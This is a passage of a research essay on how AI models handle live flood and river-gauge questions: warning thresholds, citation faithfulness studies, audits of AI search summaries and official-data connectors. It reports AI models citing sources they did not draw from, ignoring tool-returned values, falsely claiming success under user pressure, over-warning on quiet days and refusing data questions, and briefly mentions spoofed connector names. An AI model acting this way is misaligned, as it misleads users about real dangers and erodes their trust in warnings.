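Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule and usually write it as *p > C/L*, where *C* is the cost of protecting oneself and *L* is the loss if the danger strikes someone unprotected. The two forms agree because a false alarm costs *C* and a miss costs *L − C* more than a heeded warning, so the denominator adds up to *L*. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd. Running up the hill costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10, or $60 in total, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $600 in all. The boy should therefore shout if he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his shouts may then be false alarms.

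The rule requires a realistic probability. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that it holds for a perfectly calibrated forecast, in which events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The paper therefore doesn't apply the threshold directly to driver warnings, but calculates how much its predictions would be worth at many different cost ratios. A language model without a reading has no calibrated forecast. At best it has the river's long-run record, which understates the danger because people ask about rivers mostly when it rains.

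An assistant also has a third choice, which is to say that it hasn't checked and tell the user where to look. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss 50. Checking an official page costs the user 0.1, and 30% of users don't bother and behave as if the river were safe. The expected costs, with all these numbers invented, are:

| Answer | Formula | Ordinary day, *p* = 1.4% | Heavy rain, *p* = 10% |
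|---|---|---|---|
| "It's safe" | 50*p* | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| "There may be flooding, stay away" | 1 − *p* | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| "I haven't checked; here is the gauge" | 0.1 + 0.3 × 50*p* | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Under these assumptions, holding back has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 0.3% and 5.6%. Below that range, the best answer is "It's safe", and a fresh reading far below flood stage can push the probability that low. Above it, the assistant should warn the user even without a reading. A rule of answering only from a reading is therefore too strict about warnings. An assistant that knows of heavy rain upstream but can't reach the gauge should say that it has no data and that the river may be dangerous.

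When an official warning is in force, the assistant doesn't need to do this calculation, because forecasters with far better information have already decided that the danger justifies a warning. An assistant that also applied its own threshold might talk a user out of heeding the warning.

### Whether people stop listening

The simple rule assumes that everyone acts on every warning. Roulston and Smith changed that assumption by letting the share of people who respond rise with the warning threshold *w*, since a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. For people who are mildly intolerant of false alarms, they used

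*share who respond = w⁰·²*

With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the ordinary rule sets the threshold at 1%, and only 40% of people respond, compared with 79% at a threshold of 30%. If forecasts of every probability are about equally common, 30% is close to the best threshold and cuts the expected cost by about half. But this is a favourable case. When events are rare and people tolerate few false alarms, the gain is below 5%, because hardly any forecasts give a probability high enough to persuade them.

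*Socio-meteorology* (2021) reached a similar result for floods. In its model, forecasters did best with a fairly high warning threshold even when false alarms cost nothing, because each false alarm weakened the response to the next warning. Both models assume this effect rather than measure it, and Roulston and Smith note that the relationship between threshold and response is poorly understood.

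The evidence on real warnings is mixed. Most of it concerns official false alarms, meaning official warnings that no event followed, rather than warnings an assistant gives without an official alert.

The strongest evidence for a "cry wolf" effect comes from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect was about as large as that of warning lead time. The paper therefore concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

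Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that a US county's actual share of false warnings did not predict how many false alarms its residents thought they had experienced, but did predict how they responded to warnings. People also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. Fadurudeen cites surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States which suggest that fears of a cry-wolf effect may be exaggerated. Asking people whether false alarms bother them is probably a poor way to find out whether false alarms change what they do.

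Repetition and explanation seem to matter more than any single error. Mackie (2023), in a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that one false alarm usually doesn't weaken the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. People respond less over time to warnings about hazards with many false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* attributes the worst loss of response to alerts that keep failing when people take them as yes-or-no predictions, and proposes presenting them as signs of raised risk. Missed eruptions also do lasting damage to trust. The lack of warning before the 1985 Nevado del Ruiz eruption in Colombia drew enduring criticism, while people judged the 1976–77 evacuation at La Soufrière justified afterwards, although no eruption followed.

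An assistant is in some ways more like an automatic alarm in a control room than a weather office, because one person may hear from it every day. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers often set such alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, and operators who hear many false alarms trust them less, react more slowly and respond less often. The plain-prompt version of Stormwise, which reported a concern on seven of eight quiet days, would probably have the same effect on its users. Ending every answer with "check official sources", even when the answer already gives an official reading, might do the same.

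An assistant can reduce the problem by saying "I couldn't check" only when a lookup fails and by explaining the reason for each warning. It can also pass on a forecast's probability when there is one. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reviews earlier studies which found that people make better decisions with probabilities than with only a best guess, though not as good as they could. "The forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding tonight" lets someone with a horse trailer and someone with a flight to catch make different decisions, and it isn't a false alarm if the river stays in its banks.

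## Citing a source that keeps changing

An assistant that reports an official reading usually cites the source so that the user can check the answer. But a river gauge's web page changes with every new reading, so a user who opens it an hour later may see a different number and not know whether the assistant made a mistake or the river rose.

People use "citation" to mean four things: that an answer names a source, that it links to the source, that the source supports the statement, and that the model drew the answer from the source. Some of these can be true of an answer without the others.

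A model can write "According to USGS, the river is at 5 feet" without looking anything up. Grok did something similar when it attributed a cancelled warning to the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites research in which AI search engines answered without searching the live web and gave citations that users could not click.

A linked page may change before the user opens it. Suppose the assistant correctly reports a river level of 14.2 feet at 9:15 and links to the gauge's page. At 11:00 the user opens the page and sees 15.1 feet, so the correct answer looks wrong. If the assistant had instead invented a level of 14.9 feet at 9:30, a user who opened the page just as the river passed that height would think the answer was right.

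A source can support a statement that is no longer true. For example, the assistant might write "The river is at 11.8 feet" and link to a newspaper article from the previous evening that gives that figure. A checker who only compares the two texts would accept the citation, although the river has since risen by more than two feet.

The hardest case to detect is a correct, supported answer that the model did not take from the source it cites. On a dry day, a model might recall that the river usually stands near 5 feet, write "5 feet" and link to the gauge's page, which happens to show 5.0. A user who checked the link would find nothing wrong, but the same model would write "5 feet" again on 5 December, whatever the gauge showed.

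### Testing whether an answer came from its source

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. After the model answered a question with citations, they copied a few words of a cited statement into a document that it did not cite for that statement, and asked again. The added words rarely gave the document any relevant facts, so a model that cited it was probably just matching words.

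Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a rate like the 55% can mislead, because a model may cite such a document again even when no words are added to it. They repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted the rate at which this happened. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

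For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in this way in 145 of 1,123 statements (about one in eight) on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% of statements on a fourth set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained further by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully overall, so improving a model's answers doesn't necessarily improve its citations.

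This test shows that a model sometimes chooses its citation by matching words, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from memory. For a gauge reading, a developer can test that more directly by changing 14.2 feet in the returned record to 9.7 and seeing whether the answer changes. ToolFailBench similarly used returned values that differed from the ones models probably remembered.

### Measuring support

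Most research measures only whether sources support statements. It uses two figures:

*citation recall = statements that their citations support / all statements*

*citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations*

Suppose an assistant makes four statements about the bridge and cites a source for three of them:

| Statement | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
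| The river is at 14.2 feet | The gauge's latest record | Yes |
| Flood stage is 13 feet | The Weather Service's page for the gauge | Yes |
| The river is still rising | The gauge's latest record | No, one reading can't show a trend |
| The road closes at 15 feet | None | No |

Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and precision is 2 out of 3, or 67%. If the assistant dropped the citation for the third statement, precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 50%, so an evaluation needs both. Neither measures whether the answer is true, since an answer that gave only the 11.8-foot figure and a link to the newspaper article would score 100% on both.

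Tests of whether citations support answers date from 2023. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, asked models to cite passages for each sentence they wrote. Liu, Zhang and Liang audited AI search engines the same year, and the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) treats their audit as foundational. Human judges can check citations, but larger studies mostly use a model to decide whether one text supports another.

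### Audits of news answers and search summaries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20% (EBU press release, 2025).

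The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's answers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. The 37% figure probably covers only comparable questions, since the overall rate was 45%.

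Three audits in 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above many search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the test behind headlines that the summaries are right about nine times in ten. The AI company Oumi ran the test at the request of the New York Times, using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with fixed answers. Of the 1,609 summaries from Google's Gemini 3 model that Oumi could assess, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim.

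Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, issued 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 separate claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions in September. The share of claims with support varied from 57% to 89%, partly because the audits compared the claims with different texts:

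| Audit | Texts used to check a claim | Share that the texts supported |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | The full text of all pages the summary cited, except social media | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | The pages cited for that statement | 57% of cited statements, after correcting for the checker's errors |

Xu and colleagues' method is the most lenient, because a claim passes if any cited page supports it. For health summaries alone they measured 95%, far above Agnoli and colleagues' figure. Xu and colleagues' searches were also mostly short phrases, while the health questions averaged 44 words. Agnoli and colleagues found that another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation, and that summaries with better support were no more accurate.

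Webb's result has other weaknesses. Oumi judged support with its own model, whose underlying technology it promotes in the same post, and checked only a small sample of the model's judgments by hand. Oumi also could not tell whether Google's model had read more of a page than the linked passage. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google says the study has "serious holes". Popular Science's *Study* quotes a Google spokesperson's reply to the New York Times, which said most of the examples were searches people wouldn't actually do.

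Even reports about citations can change what a number means. The Decoder writes that 56% of correct answers from Gemini 3 lacked full support, up from 37% for Gemini 2. In Webb's comparison, those are percentages of all 158 questions, including the ones Google got wrong. Among correct answers, the figures would be about 60% and 42%.

### Weather in the audits

Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring how well citations support live readings. In their climate category, mostly searches such as "weather today", the cited pages supported only 48% of claims, compared with 89% overall. They attribute the gap to timing. Google's summary gave temperatures and wind speeds from a live feed, but they often saved the cited weather pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed.

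This explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed, because the pages weren't saved when Google wrote the summaries. The 48% may mix correct readings whose pages had since changed with readings that were wrong from the start, so it doesn't show how often Google gave the right temperature. School closures caused the same problem, because districts update their pages by the minute during storms.

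Asking the same question again isn't a reliable way to check an earlier answer, because the new answer may cite different pages. When Google produced summaries for the same search on different days, it cited exactly the same set of pages in only 0.24% of comparisons. An audit of live readings would have to save the official record when the answer arrives, much as RT-QA runs its code at the same time as the model. It could then check the value, station and time separately.

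The other audits are even less informative about rivers. SimpleQA's answers are fixed, so a model can get them right from memory. The EBU's journalists did check for outdated information, but in answers to questions about the news. A day-old news report may still be adequate, but a day-old river reading can miss an entire flood.

### A citation that the user can check

At the invented bridge, an answer with a checkable citation might read:

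> Yes. The river at the bridge was at 14.2 feet at 9:15 a.m. EST today, 5 December 2026, which is 1.2 feet above the flood stage of 13 feet. A flood warning is in force until 2 p.m. The river level is a provisional reading from US Geological Survey station USGS-00000000, in feet above the gauge's own zero (links: saved record, live gauge page). The flood stage and warning come from the National Weather Service, which issued alert NWS-000002 at 7:40 a.m. (links: saved alert, current alerts, flood stage page). All of this was looked up at 9:30 a.m.

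Each part of the citation prevents a particular misunderstanding:

| Part | In the answer | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | US Geological Survey, National Weather Service | An official reading looks the same as a newspaper's copy |
| Station or alert number | USGS-00000000, NWS-000002 | The user can't notice that the level comes from another river |
| Time of measurement | 9:15 a.m. EST, with the date | The user can't work out the reading's age |
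| Time of lookup | 9:30 a.m. | The user can't tell how long ago the assistant checked for newer readings or warnings |
| Unit and datum | Feet above the gauge's own zero | The user may compare the level with a threshold on another scale |
| Provisional status | "Provisional" | A later correction by the agency looks like the assistant's mistake |
| Link or stored copy | Saved record and live page | The user may find only a newer value |

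Citing both the time of a reading and the time it was looked up matters most when a gauge fails, as the one at Hunt did, because the user can see that the gauge has stopped sending data. With only the lookup time, the Hunt gauge's last reading would have seemed current for hours.

The assistant calculated the "1.2 feet above flood stage" in the first sentence by subtraction, and no agency published that figure. The answer gives both 14.2 and 13, so the user can check it without opening anything.

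The live page is better for deciding whether to drive, while the saved record is better for checking whether the assistant reported the data correctly at 9:30. But the assistant's operator keeps the saved record, so the user has to trust that the operator hasn't altered it. Where the agency's service allows it, a link that requests the data for a particular station and time lets the user check with the agency directly. However, the link may return a corrected value if the agency has since revised the provisional one.

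Any link can also stop working. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes an audit in which researchers could not scrape 27.1% of the cited addresses because the pages were inaccessible, no longer existed or weren't text. Anthropic's search tool attaches short passages to an answer, and these stored copies remain readable after the page changes. A passage from a gauge's page needs to include the time of the reading as well as the number.

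### Whether people open citations

Few people click the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 different Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a link in the AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Further analysis in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that the difference in clicks remained after controlling for the kind of search.

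The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Pew reran the searches in April to estimate what people had seen, and recorded no more than three links from each summary. It would have counted a click on a fourth link as leaving for another site. The true figure is probably still small.

People in experiments check citations more often, but still less than half the time. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Participants used the mouse to check citations in 9.8% of the answers that had any. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above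 4 out of 5.

The people who most need to check a chatbot's answer may be the least likely to do so. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people's existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether they checked an answer, and those with high trust were less inclined to consult outside sources. People who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

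### Whether a citation makes a wrong answer more convincing

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which 4,927 US participants rated how much they trusted AI-written search results on nine public issues. Reference links raised trust on average, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically significant on only three of the nine issues, including inflation and AI replacing jobs. Links also led people to click more and spend longer evaluating the results.

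Ding and colleagues found that even random citations, taken from other people's questions, raised trust in an answer, though less than relevant citations did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but this may only be because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check.

In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from AI search systems. Supporting citations made users more likely to prefer an answer (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost as large an effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect.

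People notice bad citations in some settings. *SciArena* (2025) found that users asking about scientific literature preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right statement. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Both studies concern research questions, where people expect to use the sources, and readers can see a mismatch with the reference list without opening a link.

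None of these experiments showed people a wrong live reading with a genuine official link. Li and Aral varied the links but not the accuracy of the answers, and their questions were about public issues, not immediate danger. People deciding whether to cross a flooded bridge might check more carefully, or might be in too much of a hurry to check. The evidence still suggests that a link to a real gauge page would make an outdated water level more believable, because most users would see the agency's name and not open the page.

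An answer should therefore state when a reading was taken, as in "14.2 feet at 9:15 this morning", so that even people who never look at the citation know how old it is. Students in Ouyang and Narechania's study also hovered over references more often than they clicked them, so a preview showing the station, value and time would probably reach more people than the linked page.

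## Systems that answer from live official data

An answer can state a reading's time and source only if the software that fetched the reading kept them. OceanAI, whose figure for Boston's 2024 peak came from NOAA, keeps both for ocean measurements, and WaterCopilot keeps both for a river basin in southern Africa.

### Turning a question into a request

OceanAI, built by Chen and colleagues, runs on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. When someone asks for a measurement, the model picks a function, such as one for water levels or one for sea surface temperature, and fills in the place, period and variable. The function fetches the data from NOAA and returns a record with four fields: a sentence of text, charts, the numbers, and details of the source, unit, place and period. The model then writes the answer. OceanAI also searches the web for every question, so the model receives official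 values mixed with text from other sources.

The details field records the place the user asked about separately from the place the data describes. In a sample record, the two are about 15 km apart. A flood assistant also needs both entries, because without them a reading from a gauge 15 km away would look like one taken at the user's bridge.

The sample also shows how such a field can mislead. It gives a sea surface temperature for June 2023 and names the source as CORA, a NOAA reconstruction of past coastal conditions. But according to Chen and colleagues' list of datasets, CORA ends in 2022 and OceanAI takes only water levels from it. The record may be just an illustration, but in live use a wrong source name would go straight into the answer.

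A vague question can also produce a precise but unrepresentative answer. When asked for the sea surface temperature in the Gulf of Mexico in 2019, OceanAI returned a map for a single winter day, 31 December. The caption gives the date, so a careful reader can see that the map covers only one day.

Chen and colleagues compared OceanAI with three chat products on 14 questions. The table shows how many answers they marked correct and verifiable.

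| Where the answer was | Questions | OceanAI | Gemini | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA web pages | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scientific papers and reports | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| NOAA datasets | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap on datasets is large, but the builders chose the questions to test what OceanAI was designed to do, and two of the seven ask for CORA by name. The marking was strict. Gemini got no credit for Boston's 2024 peak, although only its conversion to another datum was wrong. Seven questions are also a small sample, since a system that was right 65% of the time would get all seven right about once in 20 tries.

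All seven dataset questions are about past values, so the test doesn't show whether OceanAI would detect that a reading was too old. The closest to a live question was about Boston's highest sea level in 2025, a year that had not ended when the paper appeared in November. The chat products have changed since then, and several can now connect to outside data services.

*WaterCopilot* (Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of the same name for the Limpopo basin, which Botswana, Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe share. One tool searches policy documents and reports, and others query databases of rainfall, river flow and reservoir levels. If a user asks about rainfall without naming a place or period, the assistant asks for them, whereas some models guess and choose the wrong station. It lists its sources with each answer.

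The researchers tested it on 30 questions with RAGAS, a set of measures that a language model scores between 0 and 1:

| Measure | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the fetched material supports the answer | 0.7877 |
| Answer relevancy | Whether the answer addresses the question | 0.8571 |
| Context precision | How much of the fetched material is relevant | 0.8009 |
| Context recall | How much of the necessary material the lookup fetched | 0.7763 |

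The overall score of 0.8043 is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so a single low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. A true statement that the model adds from memory also lowers faithfulness, so a score of 0.79 doesn't mean that 21% of the statements were false. A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since an accurate copy of last week's river flow would count as perfectly faithful.

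Only nine of the 30 questions called for complex analysis of real-time data, and Vickneswaran and colleagues don't report separate scores for those nine. They acknowledge that software alone scored the answers. The results suggest that the assistant usually finds relevant material, but they don't show how often it gives the right river flow.

### Connectors to official data

OceanAI and WaterCopilot are complete assistants that their builders have to maintain. A connector is a smaller program that makes one data service available to any assistant that supports the Model Context Protocol.

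A US government pilot provides the clearest measurement of what a connector adds. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested chat assistants in July and August 2025 on two official datasets, one of local health estimates and one of federal spending. ChatGPT and Gemini gave the right number for 2.1% of the health questions that required one and for none of the spending questions. The main obstacle was reaching the data. When the researchers pasted the data service's response into the prompt, ChatGPT answered nearly every question correctly.

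They then built connectors for both datasets and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. With the connectors, it answered every health question correctly and 17 of the 19 spending questions that the tools covered. One of the two misses was a wrong answer given while part of the spending service was down. A flood assistant must avoid that mistake, because official services are most likely to go down when many people need them.

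Ordinary web search struggles partly because many official sites load their data with a script after the page opens, so a simple page reader finds only an empty frame. An AI agent that operates a full browser can load the data, but slowly. On one spending question, such an agent took more than 16 minutes, set the filters wrongly and returned a wrong answer. The connector returned the correct answer in about a minute.

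With the connectors, Mendoza and colleagues also saw the model use unsuitable tools on questions the connector didn't cover, and sometimes answer wrongly where it had previously given no answer. In early trials without connectors, ChatGPT refused to answer 22% of the data questions and Gemini refused 80%. With them, the refusal rate was 3.4%, but the models differed, so the connectors may not explain the whole drop.

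Health estimates and spending totals change slowly, so the pilot measured whether a model could reach official data, not whether the data was current. Some official bodies now offer connectors for conditions that change by the hour. MET Norway's *Concepts* describes a connector from Norway's weather service with one tool that returns the service's own weather alerts and another that returns a ten-day forecast for any point on Earth.

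The two tools cover different areas, which could cause false reassurance. Someone in northern Sweden would get a forecast, but the alerts cover only Norway. If the alert tool returned an empty list and the model reported "no warnings", the user could reasonably believe it, since the forecast from the same source was correct. Neither tool returns measurements, so a question about the temperature in Tromsø now would get a forecast. MET Norway calls the connector experimental and warns that tools may change names or disappear.

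data.public.lu's *Luxembourg MCP*, an entry on Luxembourg's official data portal, describes a connector with 21 tools, including weather warnings and water levels. Others offer documents or general datasets. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Official data.gouv.fr MCP Server* describes France's, and GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* announces a public preview from the US Government Publishing Office. Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025) notes that how well a model interprets the office's publications is beyond the office's control. The same is true of a river gauge. USGS is the authority on the 14.2 feet at the invented bridge, but not on the sentence that a model writes about it.

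A third-party connector for USGS river data, *usgs-mcp*, provides streamflow and flood stages, according to its PyPI page. It reads from an older water service that USGS is replacing but hasn't decided when to shut down. After the shutdown, the connector will stop working unless someone updates it. Mendoza and colleagues argue that agencies should build their own connectors because agency staff know the peculiarities of the data. They also propose an official list of vetted connectors. Anyone can publish a connector, and a known attack is to give its tools nearly the same names as those of a genuine one, which diverts requests to the attacker.

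Private weather companies have also connected their data to chatbots. Vaisala's *AI models can now reason with live weather data* (2025) announced a connector that gives ChatGPT and Claude access to live, past and forecast weather. AccuWeather (2026) launched an app inside ChatGPT in March that shows current conditions, forecasts, radar and government advisories in an interactive panel. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now tell you if it's actually raining outside*, users have to connect the app to their account and then call it by typing @ and choosing AccuWeather. AccuWeather calls its forecasts the most accurate, but its announcement includes no test of the answers people get in ChatGPT.

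### Who writes the number

In OceanAI and WaterCopilot, and with most connectors, the model reads the fetched data and writes the answer in its own words. It can handle a question phrased in almost any way, including the one about the horse trailer, but its answer may not match the data.

Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model's text follows its input data in *AFDBench*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write forecast discussions, the texts in which National Weather Service forecasters explain their reasoning. Each input record held one forecast for one place. The Input-Grounding score averages three checks: whether any number in the text is close to the input temperature, whether the right wind direction appears, and whether the text correctly describes the air pressure as high or low. Rewarding the model during training for matching its input raised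 the score from 0.881 to 0.940 on 1,033 discussions from two offices excluded from training.

If each shortfall came from a single failed check, about 36% of the discussions failed a check before this training and 18% afterwards. These percentages don't show how often the model altered a number, because a discussion with one correct temperature and five wrong ones would pass the temperature check. The model got full marks for temperature from the first step of training, so most of the failures probably involved wind or pressure.

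In a published example for Louisville, Kentucky, the model reported the temperature correctly but also described a low-pressure system over the Ozarks, several hundred kilometres away. The input fields cover only conditions at the station, so that detail must have come from elsewhere, probably the training text.

ToolFailBench gives more direct evidence that models ignore returned values. Even the top-scoring model did so in 1.7% of the tasks that needed a tool. Leading models may do this less often, but if 100,000 people ask about a river during a flood, a rate of 0.1% would still give 100 of them a number that did not come from the gauge.

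In another design, software inserts the number. *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons* (Chen and Ramaswami, 2024) describes DataGemma, a Google model that writes a draft with its own guess and a query beside it, such as "39 million" next to a query for California's population. Software sends the query to Data Commons, Google's public collection of statistics, replaces the guess with the fetched figure and adds a link to the source.

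The number then matches the source, but Chen and Ramaswami note that the model's later reasoning doesn't take the new figure into account. At the bridge, a model might draft "The river is at 5 feet, well below flood stage." Software would correct only the number, producing "The river is at 14.2 feet, well below flood stage."

Google also built a version that fetches the data before the model writes. Its broad statistical queries returned 38,000 tokens (words or word fragments) on average and 348,000 in one case. A river gauge reading takes up only a few lines, so length isn't a problem there. Google has since released a connector for Data Commons and now hosts it online (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*).

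The simplest design shows the official page or a panel of data, as AccuWeather's app does, and leaves the reading to the user.

| Design | Main strength | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes from fetched data | It can answer almost any wording | It may change, omit or misinterpret a value |
| Software inserts the number | The value matches the record | The words around it may contradict it |
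| The assistant shows the official page | No generated text can be wrong | The user may misread it, or it may be the wrong station's page |

Answers to flood questions are safest when software writes both the number and every word that depends on it, such as "above" or "below". The model is still useful for interpreting the question and explaining terms afterwards.

### A procedure for one flood question

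The steps below apply this division of work to the question "Is the river above flood stage?"

1. The model decides whether the question concerns a current condition. If it is unsure, it treats the question as current, since an unnecessary lookup takes only about a second.
2. Software converts the place to coordinates with a map service and finds the gauge on that river. If several gauges fit, the assistant asks the user which one is meant.
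3. Software requests the newest reading, the flood stage and the official alerts for that point. It marks each result as found, none found, failed or not covered.
4. Software checks the status of what came back. It drops alerts that are tests, have expired, no longer apply or cover a different area. It rejects a reading that comes from another station or has no time.
5. Software checks that the reading and the flood stage use the same unit and datum. If they don't and the agency publishes no conversion, it makes no comparison.
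6. Software calculates the reading's age and decides whether the reading still settles the question.
7. Software puts the value and the verdict into a sentence that a person wrote in advance.
8. Software adds the station, the time of the reading, the source and a link, and names anything that it could not check.
9. The model may add an explanation, such as what flood stage means. Software leaves this step out if the verdict is "unknown" or an alert is active.

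The sixth step applies the age tolerance in both directions:

```
gap = reading - flood_stage

if gap > 0:
    limit = gap / fastest_fall
    verdict = "above"
else:
    limit = -gap / fastest_rise
    verdict = "below"

if age >= limit:
    verdict = "unknown"

if verdict == "below" and alerts != "none found":
    verdict = "unknown"
```

The last rule exists because a flood warning may mean the river is about to rise faster than the developer assumed. It also applies when the alert lookup fails.

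Step 9 is strict because a simple program can't reliably detect reassurance, as Fadurudeen's phrase search showed. As a result, someone with a horse trailer gets no tailored advice during a flood. A developer who finds this too strict could let the model choose from sentences of advice that emergency managers have approved.

Suppose three people ask the question at 9:30 a.m. on 5 December under different circumstances. Flood stage is 13 feet, and the developer assumes the river can rise at most 5 feet per hour and fall at most 1 foot per hour.

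| | Fresh reading | Old reading | Failed lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest reading | 14.2 ft at 9:15 a.m. | 12.4 ft at 1:15 a.m. | Request timed out |
| Age | 15 minutes | 8 hours 15 minutes | No reading |
| Gap to flood stage | 1.2 ft above | 0.6 ft below | No reading |
| Age limit | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | No reading |
| Alerts | Flood warning until 2 p.m. | Flood warning until 2 p.m. | Request timed out |
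| Verdict | Above | Unknown | Unknown |

With the fresh reading, the assistant answers:

> Yes. The river at the bridge was at 14.2 feet at 9:15 a.m., 1.2 feet above flood stage (US Geological Survey, provisional). The National Weather Service has a flood warning in effect until 2 p.m.

With the old reading, it answers:

> I can't tell whether the river is above flood stage now. The gauge last reported 12.4 feet at 1:15 a.m. and has sent nothing since (US Geological Survey, provisional). The National Weather Service has a flood warning in force until 2 p.m.

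After the failed lookup, the answer is:

> I don't know the river's level or whether a flood warning is in force, because the gauge and alert services did not respond at 9:31 a.m. Don't drive onto a road that is under water. The National Weather Service's page for this gauge is linked here.

If a user replies "just tell me yes or no", they get the same first sentence again, because the model doesn't write that sentence. This kind of pressure led to false claims of success in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

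The procedure depends most on its early steps, because none of the checks run if the model doesn't recognise a request for a riverside walk as a question about current conditions. The assumed maximum rate of rise is another weak point, since the Guadalupe at Comfort once rose about ten times as fast. A developer would need to test the whole procedure on recorded floods before relying on it.

### Whether a link would be enough

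A critic could say that the assistant should link to the official page instead. The page shows the agency's latest published reading, the agency is responsible for it, and a model can't introduce errors into it. A link is also easy to provide, and it still works when the developer's software for reading the data breaks.

But the assistant still has to find the right gauge, so linking avoids only the errors it could make after that. The user has to do the rest, which at the bridge means finding the level, the flood stage and any warning, checking the time of the reading, and comparing the numbers in the right datum. Many people would not complete these steps. Pew found that few people click the links in AI summaries, though more might if the link were the whole answer. Many also struggle with even a basic tide table.

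Mendoza and colleagues warn that when an assistant does more than link to an official site, citing the site can lend authority to numbers that the model queried wrongly or made up. This objection is therefore stronger against an assistant that writes freely than against one whose software copies the value from the record.

A link is the right answer when the lookup fails or the place has no data service. Otherwise, the assistant can give both the reading and the link. An experiment could measure how much the extra text helps by giving some people only the link and others the full answer, then recording who correctly decided whether to cross.

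### Coverage and languages

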